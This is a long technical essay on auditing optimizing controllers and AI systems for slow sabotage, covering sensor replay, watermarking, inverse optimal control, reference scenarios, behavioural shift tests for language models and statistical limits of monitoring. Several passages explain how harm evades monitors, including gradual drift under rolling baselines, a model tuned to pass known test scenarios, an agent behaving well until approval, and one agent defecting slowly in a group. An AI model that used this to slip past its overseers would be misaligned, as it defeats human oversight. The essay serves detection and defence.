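| Sensor drift or a falsified sensor | Normal readings, while another instrument disagrees | Often with a small lasting bias | Yes | A calibrated, independent instrument |
| Change in feed | Several variables shift together, close to a delivery | No, until someone updates the model | Yes | Delivery records and analysis of the feed |
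| Shifted target | The average settles at a new level with the usual variation | Yes | No, by a constant amount | The target in the running controller |
| Shifted weight | Deviations grow or shrink, and corrections become weaker or stronger | Yes | No, and the gap grows with the deviation | The weights in the running controller |

The table assumes one cause at a time and a good model of the plant. Real cases are messier.

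Valves are the most commonly suspected cause of oscillation. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) cites earlier research that attributed 30% of oscillation problems to them. Friction holds a sticking valve in place until the command has changed enough to overcome it, and then the valve jumps too far. Measuring the valve's position would make this easy to confirm, but *Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment* (2026) notes that few plants do so. At the others, engineers have to infer the fault from the command and the flow.

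A faulty valve may not be the cause of a control loop's poor performance. Desborough and Miller describe a South African refinery where seven valves in poorly performing loops all failed a standard test, but only three were limiting performance. An investigator who stopped after finding the faulty valve would have misdiagnosed the other four loops.

A change in feed is difficult to separate from a change in the plant, because both make the controller's predictions worse. *Discriminating between disturbance and process model mismatch in model predictive control*, by Harrison and Qin, uses the pattern of the prediction errors to tell them apart. When a predictive controller's estimates are optimal, each error is uncorrelated with earlier ones. If the errors are correlated, the number of past errors needed to describe the pattern indicates whether the disturbances have changed or the model no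 longer fits the plant.

People can also cause harmful changes in good faith. In one plant that Desborough and Miller describe, an environmental team tightened the packing around leaking valves. This reduced emissions but made the valves stick, and weeks later a control engineer had the packing loosened again. They also describe a night operator who retunes a controller for maximum output and doesn't tell the day shift, which is trying to save energy. The day operator gets a series of alarms and switches the controller to manual. In such a case, the commands would differ from the approved controller's and performance would get worse, as in sabotage. The control system's event log would show who changed the tuning and when, and asking that person might be enough to explain the change.

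### When the readings are false

All these comparisons depend on accurate measurements. Stuxnet, for example, played recorded normal readings to the control room during its pressure attack. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residuals near zero while driving the plant into any state. The defender therefore needs at least one measurement that the attacker cannot alter.

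The simplest check is a second sensor. The operator can keep it independent by giving it its own wiring and recorder and having another department calibrate it.

A *balance* checks many instruments together, because material and energy cannot disappear. Suppose a plant's meters record 1,000 tonnes of feed in a week and 960 tonnes of product and waste, while its stocks grow by 10 tonnes, leaving 30 tonnes unaccounted for. If each meter has a random error of 1%, their combined error is about 14 tonnes, so a gap of 30 is worth checking but could still be chance. If the gap returns every week, chance is no longer plausible, and either a meter is out of calibration or material is going somewhere it shouldn't. An operator can check energy the same way, by comparing the heat that a controller reports delivering with the reading on an electricity meter that belongs to the utility.

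Laboratory samples are slower than sensor readings because someone has to draw them by hand and wait for the analysis. This delay would make them useless against an attack lasting minutes, but it hardly matters when the sabotage takes months. An intruder in the control network cannot alter the contents of a sealed bottle. If the laboratory keeps part of each sample that stays stable in storage, an auditor can also have old samples retested, which is impossible with a sensor reading.

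### Adding a known random signal

*Watermarking* tests whether a reading comes from the plant as it is running now. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and records it. In the room example, it might slightly raise or lower the heater's power every few minutes. Live thermometer readings will show faint traces of these changes, whereas a recording from last week will show traces of last week's.

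Suppose the residuals normally have a variance of 1 and the watermark contributes 0.5 to the variance of the readings. The model receives the current watermark as an input, so it normally predicts the watermark's effect and the residual variance stays at 1. During a replay, the readings contain an old watermark instead of the current one. The old watermark's effect and the model's prediction of the current one each add 0.5 to the residual variance, which doubles to 2.

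A stronger watermark makes a replay easier to detect, but it also disturbs the process and wears out equipment. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the strength continually, keeping the watermark weak during normal operation and strengthening it when the readings become suspicious.

DynaMark was tested on a software emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, against an attacker who replayed old readings while reversing the commands to the machine. It used 70% less watermark energy than watermarks of constant strength and detected the replay after about one reading on average. On a real stepper motor, the monitor detected an attack with certainty within five readings.

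To measure how much control quality suffered, Aftabi and colleagues also trained versions of DynaMark that each optimized for only one of its goals. The table gives these versions' average results on the emulator, with disturbance to the machine's normal movement shown relative to the full system's.

| What the training rewarded | Disturbance to control | Average delay before an alarm | Readings during the attack that raised an alarm |
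|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, control quality and low energy | 1 | 1 reading | 69% |
| Detection only | 99 | None | 99.8% |
| Low energy only | 0.06 | 34 readings | 5% |

Removing the last one-reading delay in detection made the disturbance about a hundred times larger. A weak watermark with a longer delay suits slow sabotage better, because an attacker who hides months of damage behind old recordings has to keep replaying them, so the operator can let the evidence build up over days.

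The tests set the false-alarm rate at 0.5% per reading. At that rate, a controller that takes a reading every second would raise a false alarm about every three minutes, so a plant would need a stricter threshold, which would delay real alarms. The simulated attacker also reversed the commands outright, a far larger change than 2%.

The watermark has to stay secret from anyone who might falsify the readings, including the engineers who can edit the controller. Even then, it shows only that the sensor is responding to the live plant. A thermometer that reads one degree high still responds to every small change in the heater's power, so watermarking does not replace an independent instrument. Watermarking also can't detect a changed weight in the objective, because the readings are still genuine.

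### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Two other US agencies and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-authored it. The guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

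It warns that a model may drift, becoming less accurate when it receives data unlike its training data or when the production process changes. Operators should log the inputs and outputs of AI components, set safe operating bounds that reveal drift, and maintain a "known good state" from which they can restore the system. They should also log AI decisions under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines, which would help an investigator tell whether an engineer or an AI agent made a change.

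This advice can miss slow sabotage because CISA treats drift as a loss of accuracy, and a controller with a changed objective can predict the plant as accurately as before. The guidance also recommends continually updating models with new data, so the known good state can serve as a fixed reference only if the operator dates it, stores it separately and doesn't overwrite it with each update.

CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI does update control logic, safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors should trigger human intervention. CISA also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" and that staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses. Langner observed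 that staff at Natanz could have heard the centrifuges change speed, which supports this advice. Anyone who approves changes to the control logic should also see the total change from the approved baseline, as in the log entries.

Operators should decide in advance when to switch from AI to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety threshold. They should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI system, and ask suppliers for the ability to disable AI features. CISA warns that people may lose the skills to run equipment by hand if they rely on AI for too long, so manual control may not work as a fallback unless operators practise it.

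Slow sabotage makes a performance threshold a less reliable trigger for switching from the AI to the conventional controller, because the AI may still perform well on measures that somebody has gradually changed. The threshold should therefore use independent measurements and approved limits. The conventional controller also needs its own copy of the approved targets. If it reads them from the same configuration file as the AI, the altered targets will remain in force after the switch.

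## Working out what the controller now optimizes

If the running controller and a copy of the approved one give different commands on the same readings, something in the controller has changed, but the difference alone doesn't show what it now optimizes. Often nobody kept an approved copy, or the log is missing or looks doubtful. A learning controller's log can be complete and still be no help, because it contains only thousands of parameters that nobody can interpret. In all these cases, the auditor can try to infer the controller's objective from its actions.

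Control engineers call this *inverse optimal control* because it reverses the usual problem of finding the best actions for a given cost. It starts with the actions and looks for a cost that would make them the best ones. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, credit the idea to the control theorist Kalman. Its counterpart in machine learning is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every such method relies on a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the objective leads to actions. The usual assumption is that the agent picks the best action, or nearly the best.

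### Recovering the weights of the temperature controller

Suppose the temperature controller acts once per reading. Let x_t be the room's deviation from target at reading t, and u_t the heating or cooling applied until the next reading. Then:

x_(t+1) = x_t + u_t + noise

The controller minimises the long-run average of q × x² + r × u². Write the future cost of starting at deviation x as P × x², plus a constant for the noise. Applying u costs r × u² now and P × (x + u)² later, and the sum is smallest when r × u + P × (x + u) = 0. The best action is therefore u = −Kx, with K = P/(r + P). For P to be consistent with itself, it must also satisfy P = q + r × K² + P × (1 − K)². Eliminating P leaves:

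q/r = K²/(1 − K)

(The earlier formula, K = √(q/r), is for a controller that adjusts the heating continuously. The two nearly agree when K is small.)

If the approved ratio q/r is 1, K is 0.618. If someone halves q, K falls to 0.5. With exact records, the auditor can detect the change from a single reading. Suppose the room is 1.2 degrees below target and the controller applies 0.6 units of heat. Then K is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, and q/r is K²/(1 − K) = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The approved controller would have applied 0.74 units.

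Real records contain errors, so the auditor should fit a line through many pairs of readings and actions. If the noise in the room has a standard deviation of 1 and each recorded action is off by about 0.1, five pairs are enough to separate the two values of K by three standard errors.

The temperature is much weaker evidence. With a noise variance of 1, the variance of the temperature is 1/(1 − (1 − K)²), which rises only from 1.17 to 1.33 when q is halved. By the lower bound on detection time, a test with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm would need roughly 500 temperature readings to detect the change. An operator who can store only one extra stream of data should therefore store the commands.

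### Why several objectives can fit

Multiplying the weights q and r by ten does not change any action, as *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) points out for controllers of this type. The auditor can therefore recover only the ratio of q to r.

If the target is unknown, it has to be estimated along with K. For example, a controller might apply 1 unit of heat at 19 degrees and 0.5 units at 20 degrees. On the line through these points, heat falls by 0.5 units per degree and reaches zero at 21 degrees, so K is 0.5 and the target is 21. Two different temperatures are enough here, but *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) shows that some targets can't be determined from the controller's behavior. If the objective gives no weight to humidity, for instance, any humidity target fits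 the data equally well.

Larger controllers have more weights than their behaviour can determine. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) analyses predictive controllers with quadratic costs and no limits. Such a controller's action is a straight-line function of its measurements, or the equivalent in more dimensions. With one measurement and one action, the line has a slope and an offset, so the data can determine at most two numbers. If three are unknown, recording for longer can't determine them all.

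More data helps only if it shows the controller in a new kind of situation. Suppose a controller heats two halls that always warm up and cool down together. Years of readings would show how it responds when both halls are cold, but not which hall it would favour if only one were. Jin and colleagues proved that all objectives that fit the observed actions predict the same actions for every combination of temperatures that follows this familiar pattern. In other conditions their predictions can differ, and the largest possible difference grows in proportion to the distance from the familiar conditions.

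An auditor may not need the exact weights. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) considers cases where the cost function is unidentifiable, and concludes that the best one can do is find some cost function that reproduces the controller's true response. Such a cost function is enough to show that the response is no longer the approved one.

Investigators can also use a recovered objective to predict what the controller will do after its design changes. Jin and colleagues used eight observations of a simulated controller that planned ten steps ahead to predict its actions if it planned only four or two steps ahead. The average errors were 0.16 and 0.38 with the recovered objective, compared with 0.70 and 1.86 with a rule fitted directly to the observed actions. Adding 5% noise to the recorded actions made little difference.

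### Errors that look like sabotage

A wrong behavioural model can make an unmodified controller look sabotaged. Suppose the auditor doesn't trust the controller's thermometer and uses a separate one with a random error of 0.5 degrees. The approved controller responds to the true temperature with K = 0.618. But the errors in the auditor's readings flatten the fitted line, so the auditor estimates K at about 0.51, which gives a ratio of 0.53. The auditor would wrongly conclude that someone had nearly halved q. To estimate the objective, the auditor should use the readings that the controller received, and check separately whether those readings were accurate.

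Limits cause a similar mistake. When the heater is at full power, the command shows only that the controller's objective called for that much heat or more. If someone has secretly lowered the maximum, an auditor who assumes the old one will underestimate the weight the controller gives to avoiding cold. Skalse and Abate cite research by Freedman and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about the available actions sometimes led to catastrophic errors in the inferred reward.

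If the controller is a trained policy, the auditor also has to distinguish a wrong reward from poor training, because a badly trained controller with the right reward can act like a well-trained one with the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate describe a theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning both the reward and the behavioural model from one stream of actions always allows degenerate solutions. The auditor therefore needs evidence of training quality from outside that stream. One way to get it is to train several new policies on the approved reward, using the original procedure, and see how much they differ from each other. If the running policy lies well outside that spread, poor training becomes a less likely explanation.

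Observing the controller in more than one environment also reduces the ambiguity about its objective, as Cao and colleagues showed. A plant operator can approximate this by comparing the controller's behavior in summer and winter, or at two sites that run the same controller.

### Checking whether one objective fits the whole record

An auditor can sometimes show that an objective changed without estimating it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) borrows a test that economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases are consistent with any fixed set of preferences.

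Suppose a controller can spend €4 an hour on heating two halls. In March a unit of heat costs €1 in hall A and €2 in hall B, and the controller buys two units, both for hall B. In June the prices are reversed, and it buys two units, both for hall A. Each time, two units for the other hall would have cost only €2 and left money for more heat. The choices therefore imply that the controller preferred heating hall B in March and hall A in June, and no fixed objective that always values more heat can explain both.

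The method rests on Afriat's theorem, which extends this to any number of observations. If the choices contain no such contradiction, at least one fixed objective explains them all, and the theorem gives a way to construct a family of such objectives. Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate is of little use here because many different objectives lead to the same choices, and recommends reporting the whole set.

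If everything else that matters to the controller stayed the same, a contradiction means either that the objective changed or that the controller was not optimizing consistently. Otherwise, a fixed objective could produce both choices, for example if hall B was full of people in March and empty in June. A record without contradictions does not prove that the objective stayed the same, because a small shift in the weights may never produce a choice that clashes with an earlier one.

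### Tracking an objective that changes

Slow sabotage moves the objective while the auditor is collecting data. Fitting one set of weights to the whole year gives an average that was perhaps never in force. Fitting each week separately gives estimates that jump around with the noise. Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, combines the two by choosing the series of weights that minimises:

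misfit to the observed decisions + λ × total change in the weights between periods

A large λ produces a nearly constant estimate, and a small one lets the estimate follow every fluctuation. Cha also gives a version that updates as each decision arrives. The auditor should compare the resulting series of estimates with the approved baseline.

Li and Burdick had earlier developed a method that adjusts its estimate of the objective slightly with every new action. It stores only the latest observation and the current estimate, so it can run for years with little memory or computation. The starting estimate is lost unless the operator saves a copy.

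A controller that is still learning needs a different method because its actions are not yet the best ones for its reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) infer the reward from the direction in which the policy moves. They group consecutive runs into bundles, estimate one policy for each bundle, then look for a reward that would have pushed each policy towards the next. Larger bundles provide more data for each estimate but mix policies that differ more. The method assumes that the observer knows how fast the agent learns and which update rule it uses, and can see every state and action. A plant's operator may well meet these conditions, but an outside auditor usually won't.

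*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2019) takes a simpler approach that suits a fixed reference. It learns a reward from an agent's normal behaviour and flags new behaviour that scores poorly under that reward. It also estimates how certain each score is, so that a person can examine the doubtful cases.

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from small simulations. Cha used two stylised resource-allocation problems, Li and Burdick two simulated benchmark environments, and Sivakumar and colleagues simple simulated movement tasks. Two other studies used real data, but not from industrial controllers. Oh and Iyengar analysed public records of movement, and *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fitted changing cost weights to people's recorded arm movements. Working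 plants also have active limits, worn valves and operators who override the controller. An operator should therefore first test any of these methods on past retunings whose dates and sizes are known, because a method that can't find those won't find sabotage.

### Reference scenarios

Running the same reference scenarios through the controller every month is often easier and requires no behavioural model. When the baseline is approved, the operator writes the scenarios and records the approved controller's commands. Each month, the operator runs the scenarios away from the plant on an exact copy of the controller taken directly from the device.

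In the table below, the approved controller has K = 0.618 and a maximum heater power of 2 units. Each other column shows its commands after one change, assuming the controller reduces any command above the maximum to the maximum.

| Scenario | Approved | q halved | Target lowered by 0.5 degrees | Maximum power lowered to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees below approved target | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 |
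| 1 degree below | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 4 degrees below | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The lowered limit is visible only in severe cold, which hides the other two changes. A set of only ordinary days would not reveal the lowered limit, and neither would years of records from mild winters.

The set should therefore include some ordinary conditions, at least one scenario that pushes the controller past each limit, and rare conditions in which a harmful objective would lead to different actions than the approved one. To find these rare conditions, the operator can list a few objectives that someone might want to substitute, such as saving energy at the expense of comfort or favouring one customer over another. A computer can then search for inputs where the approved objective and a substitute lead to the most different choices. Jin and colleagues' result also suggests including combinations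 that the plant rarely produces, such as one hall hot and the other cold. Dangerous conditions can be tested safely because the tests run on a copy.

Anyone who knows the scenarios could retrain a policy to answer them correctly and act differently elsewhere. This can also happen innocently, if developers check their work against the scenarios and gradually tune the policy to pass. Part of the set should therefore stay with someone who has no access to the controller, ideally outside the department that tunes it. The operator can log a hash of these secret scenarios when the baseline is approved, to prove later that nobody chose them to fit an accusation. A secret scenario is less useful once it has run on a machine that the suspects can read, so the auditor should replace some after each test. The rest of the set has to stay fixed, because only repeated scenarios let the auditor compare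 results over years.

Honest retuning changes the answers too. When the organisation approves a new baseline, it should record the new answers next to the old ones instead of replacing them. The predicted effect in each log entry should include which answers will move and by how much. If an engineer says a change affects only mild weather, but the answer for severe cold has moved, the engineer should explain why.

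### Behavioural tests for language models

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor has to compare distributions of answers. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that needs only the ability to send prompts to the approved model and the current one. A separate program scores each answer between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. As in an e-process, the test bets that the two models' scores differ, and it raises an alarm when its bankroll has grown twentyfold. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. A small neural network learns from earlier answers how to bet. The auditor can also set a tolerance, which reduces the return on every bet so that the bankroll tends to grow only if the difference is larger than the tolerance.

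Richter and colleagues used further training to remove the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and tried the test on ten altered versions of each. With Llama 3 and up to 2,000 answers per run, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer answers for versions that had changed more. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three original models.

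They also trained Llama 3 on five groups of apparently harmless tasks. With 4,000 answers per run and a tolerance equal to the effect of changing only the sampling settings, the test detected all five models every time. The most toxic model, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse fewer requests. An auditor therefore can't tell from an update's stated purpose which behaviours need testing.

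The approved model has to remain the fixed reference through every later update. The test also requires a way to score the behaviour, and nobody yet has one for some behaviours, such as deception. Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger. Reference scenarios for rare conditions can catch some of these changes, but only if somebody thinks of the right condition.

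*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where the auditor can guess the motive. A company that hosts an openly available model and charges by the length of its answers could earn more by secretly training the model to write longer ones. The auditor has the original model, so they can train a copy to write longer answers, as a guess at what the company might have done. For each answer from the company, the auditor divides its probability under this copy by its probability under the original. They multiply these ratios together and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 20.

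The researchers tested this with simulated providers, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, and ran 100 trials per setting. They compared it with a test that spread its bets over a range of possible modifications. The margin in the table is the smallest gain that would make the change worthwhile for the provider.

| Model and margin | Answers needed, trained guess | False alarms | Answers needed, range of modifications | False alarms |
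|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.08 | 0% | 1.02 | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 6.61 | 6% | 20.36 | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 5.31 | 1% | 9.47 | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 4.40 | 3% | 6.23 | 9% |

The test was designed to give at most 5% false alarms, and 6 in 100 trials is consistent with that. A handful of answers is far fewer than the hundreds Richter and colleagues needed, but the task was also much easier. The auditor knew the motive, had the original model's parameters and looked for a single change, longer answers to the prompt "Once upon a time". Harris and colleagues did not audit a live service. If the provider's real aim were something else, such as promoting one product, a test trained to find long answers could take much longer to detect it or miss it.

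### Auditing a recommender from outside

People affected by an optimizer often can't see its commands or parameters, or test a copy of it. On X, Elon Musk's social network, outsiders see only what happens to the posts that the recommender system ranks. In 2024 the media researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic searched public engagement counts for a structural break, a date after which the numbers follow a different pattern. They found one around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president. Afterwards, Musk's posts received about 138% more views and 238% more reposts, a larger rise than for the other accounts in the comparison. Republican-leaning accounts also gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, but not likes or reposts.

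These findings are consistent with someone changing the recommender to favour Musk. But 13 July was also the day a gunman shot Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and interest in the election surged. Comparing Musk with other accounts rules out a surge that lifted everyone equally, but not a surge of interest in Musk, who had just become one of the best-known figures in the campaign. A break in outcomes shows when something changed, but the cause could be the ranking, the users or the news. Test accounts with fixed behaviour, used before and after the date, would have separated changes in the ranking from changes in users' behaviour, as reference scenarios do for a controller, but they have to be set up before the change happens.

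Regulators can demand the internal records that would show whether anyone changed X's ranking in July 2024. In January 2025 the European Commission ordered X to hand over documents about its recommender and to preserve those about future changes. In July 2025 prosecutors in Paris opened a criminal investigation into suspected manipulation of the algorithm. In January 2026 the Commission widened its inquiry into the recommender when it opened another into Grok on X. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with European rules. The approval does not establish whether anyone changed the ranking in July 2024. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 3 December 2026) still treats the Grok investigation as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing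 rules.

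## How much harm can stay below the alarm

A monitor has to ignore small deviations, or it would raise an alarm whenever the weather changed. Harm that stays within that tolerance can continue for a long time. An operator can estimate the size of the tolerance, decide whether it is acceptable, and pay to reduce it if it isn't, but can't eliminate it.

### Fixed and rolling references

The amount of harm that can stay below the alarm depends heavily on what the monitor compares new data with. Suppose the room cools by 0.01 standard deviations a day, roughly the effect of one 2% cut to q each week, and the operator compares each day's temperature with the average of the previous 30 days. Those days were 0.01 to 0.30 standard deviations warmer, or 0.155 on average, so the cooling never looks larger than about 0.16 standard deviations. After a year, the room would be 3.65 standard deviations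 colder, and the monitor would still show a drop of about 0.16.

With a fixed reference, the operator would see the full 3.65, but also every legitimate change. If the organisation lowered the target by half a degree to save fuel, the readings would move by 3.3 standard deviations, and a Shewhart chart would alarm on most days until someone updated the reference.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested this trade-off on simulated groups of AI agents. Five language-model agents answered 50 questions and learned new answers by asking each other. The answers to ten of the questions changed over time. At each step, a program summarised the group's behaviour as one number. A chart with fixed limits, calibrated on steps 100 to 300, soon raised repeated alarms because the agents kept learning. A chart that took its limits from the latest 200 steps raised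 few alarms.

The researchers then made one agent give a planted reply to a growing share of questions from step 400 onwards, up to 75%. When the share grew over 10 steps, the rolling chart raised several alarms in a row. When it grew over 800 steps, the limits moved along with the data and most readings stayed inside them. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the fast increase, then partly recovered. After the slow increase, it declined gradually and settled at a lower level than after the fast one.

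To measure how often this happens, Helm and colleagues ran 100 simulations with no defection, 100 with fast defection (over 100 steps) and 100 with slow defection (over 800 steps). They replaced the language model with a simple program that imitated it, because several hundred runs with a real one would have cost too much. Slow defection set off fewer alarms than fast defection at every threshold they tried. With the threshold at five standard deviations, the alarm rate for slow defection was almost the same as for no defection.

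They also proved that a rolling chart can detect a lasting shift only while its window is filling with data from after the shift. With a 30-day window, a sudden shift appears at half its size after 15 days and disappears after 30. From then on, the chart alarms only as often as it would by chance. A CUSUM test with a rolling reference has the same weakness, because nothing new accumulates once the window contains only data from after the shift.

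Their main theorem goes further. For any displacement of the group's behaviour up to a certain ceiling, and with enough sabotaged agents, some gradual course of sabotage achieves that displacement while barely raising the chance of an alarm at any step. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Normal readings are independent, come from one unchanging distribution and contain few extreme values.
- Up to some total, the displacement is proportional to the number of sabotaged answers.
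- The effect on each reading shrinks as sabotaged answers become rarer.
- The total effect becomes more predictable as the number of sabotaged agents grows.

Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations break the first assumption, and they do not derive the other three from observed behaviour. The theorem therefore shows that a rolling reference can fail completely, but not how often it would do so in practice.

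They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate honest learning and detect every slow saboteur, but they have proved this only for the two kinds of chart they studied. The rolling chart fails to detect slow sabotage, and the fixed chart fails to tolerate learning. The conjecture is plausible for monitors that use only behavioural data, because a doubled heating price and thirty-four cuts to q can each lead to the same room temperature. It is unclear whether it would still hold for an operator who also has price records, approvals and stated reasons.

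Another option is to average over all past data instead of a recent window. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied how much false data it takes to move the centre of a detector that learns the centre of normal data and flags anything beyond a set radius from it. With a fixed-length window, the amount grows in proportion to the distance moved. When the detector averages over all past data, the amount grows exponentially, because each new reading counts for less as the history gets longer. For a detector that starts with 100 readings, moving the centre by three radii takes about 300 false readings with the simplest kind of window and about 1,900 with all past data.

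Unlimited memory also makes the detector very slow to adapt to legitimate change. However, Kloft and Laskov found a second protection that doesn't depend on memory. If an attacker supplies only a limited share of the data, the displacement has a strict upper limit, however long the attack lasts. An operator who must use a rolling reference should therefore build it from several instruments or sites that no single person controls.

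### The largest total that can go unseen

With a fixed reference, the operator can calculate roughly how much harm could escape detection. By the lower bound on detection time, a constant shift of size d in normally distributed data takes about 2s² log(1/α) / d² readings to detect, where s is the standard deviation and α the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the harm is proportional to the shift, the total harm over T readings is d × T. For the shift to last all T readings without detection, d can be at most about s × √(2 log(1/α) / T). Multiplying by T gives:

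largest unseen total ≈ s × √(2T log(1/α))

With daily readings for a year and α = 1%, this is about 58 standard-deviation-days, where one standard-deviation-day is a shift of one standard deviation lasting one day. For the room, with s = 0.15 degrees, that is 8.7 degree-days, the same as being 0.024 degrees too cold all year, which nobody would notice or care about. For a plant that makes 1,000 tonnes a day, with unexplained daily losses that have a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, the same formula gives 580 tonnes a year. That is 0.16% of output, but it could be worth a lot of money.

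The total grows with the square root of time because a longer period allows more harm but also provides more evidence. Doubling the period from one year to two raises the total by only 41%. The table shows how other changes would affect the one-year figure.

| Change to the example | Largest unseen total, in standard-deviation-days |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| Two years instead of one | 82 |
| 10% chance of a false alarm instead of 1% | 41 |
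| An instrument with half the noise | 29 |
| Half of each day's deviation carries over to the next day | 100 |
| An audit every quarter that is sure to find the change | 29 |

The last figure assumes that the audit ends the sabotage. If the auditors only restore the settings and restart the statistical test, a saboteur who remains in place could do 29 standard-deviation-days of harm each quarter, or 116 over the year, twice as much as with no audit. The operator should therefore keep the test running through each audit, unless the audit has explained the evidence collected so far.

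These figures assume that s and the baseline are accurate and that the shift is constant. They also describe the best possible test, so a real chart will usually allow more harm before it raises an alarm, especially if the operator tuned it to a larger shift. Because the formula uses an average detection time, a saboteur could also go undetected for longer by chance.

*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) proves a similar law for CUSUM. The adversary knows the false-alarm interval and chooses a constant drift accordingly. The most damage the adversary can do, measured as the drift multiplied by the average detection delay, grows with the square root of the false-alarm interval. The paper's formulas put it at about 0.77 × s × √(interval), or 24 standard-deviation-days for an interval of 1,000 days. An operator who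 wants a quarter as many false alarms must therefore accept twice the worst-case damage. Even these figures are optimistic, because the paper's CUSUM is tuned to the exact drift the adversary chose.

Harm is not always proportional to the shift. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extended the analysis to readings taken at discrete times and to other kinds of harm. If harm grows almost with the square of the shift, small shifts do so little damage that the total undetected harm hardly increases with the false-alarm interval. If harm grows only with the square root of the shift, even small shifts do substantial damage, and the worst undetected total grows with the interval to the power of three quarters. Operators should concentrate their best instruments on harms of this second kind.

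### Changes too small for behavioural tests

A learned policy has no single reading like room temperature, so its operator has to compare outputs on test inputs. Nagaraj proves that every such test has a detection floor, which a more sensitive test can lower but not remove. A model's outputs vary continuously with its parameters, so a small enough change to the parameters, in any direction, alters the outputs by less than the test can detect.

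The theorem doesn't establish how large a change can go undetected. It gives no formula or rate for this limit and doesn't relate it to the amount of data the system reports, so an undetected change could be harmless or serious. Since distance in parameters is a poor guide to behaviour, an operator should state the tolerance in terms of behaviour, such as how often the policy may choose an action other than the approved one.

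Nagaraj recommends combining continuous monitoring with periodic direct inspection of the model. The longest safe gap between inspections is the tolerated change divided by the fastest possible rate of hidden drift. If the operator can tolerate 2% of actions changing and the drift could reach half a percentage point a month, inspections should be at most four months apart. Nagaraj gives no way to derive the drift rate, so the operator has to assume a maximum rate or enforce one.

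### Approving a system once and then trusting it

Some organisations test a system thoroughly, approve it and then stop checking. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows that this guarantees little, because no test before approval can distinguish an honest system from an adversary that behaves identically until then. After checking stops, the expected number of extra failures grows in proportion to the time in use. Suppose the failure rate could rise from 10% to 30% of days after approval, and the test passes honest systems at least 95% of the time. In the worst case, the expected number of extra failures is then at least 69 in the first year and 693 over ten years. A stricter test doesn't reduce these numbers if it passes honest systems equally often.

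Singh measured the effect with an agent doing simulated banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools. All 48 assessments ended in approval. After each one, Singh ran the agent twice from the same point for four more tasks, once with an attacker interfering and once without. The agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks with interference and in none of 191 without it (one task timed out).

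Continued monitoring improves the guarantee if an alarm permanently stops the system. Singh's monitor resembles an e-process that spreads its bets over many possible failure rates. It limits how far failures can exceed the number expected at a reference rate, and this limit grows roughly with the square root of the time in use. With one pass-or-fail result a day, a reference rate of 10% and a 1% chance of a false alarm, the limit is about 49 excess failures in a year and 167 in ten years. It holds against any adversary, including one who can read the monitor's current total. Unlike the calculation for constant shifts, it doesn't require the failure rate to stay the same.

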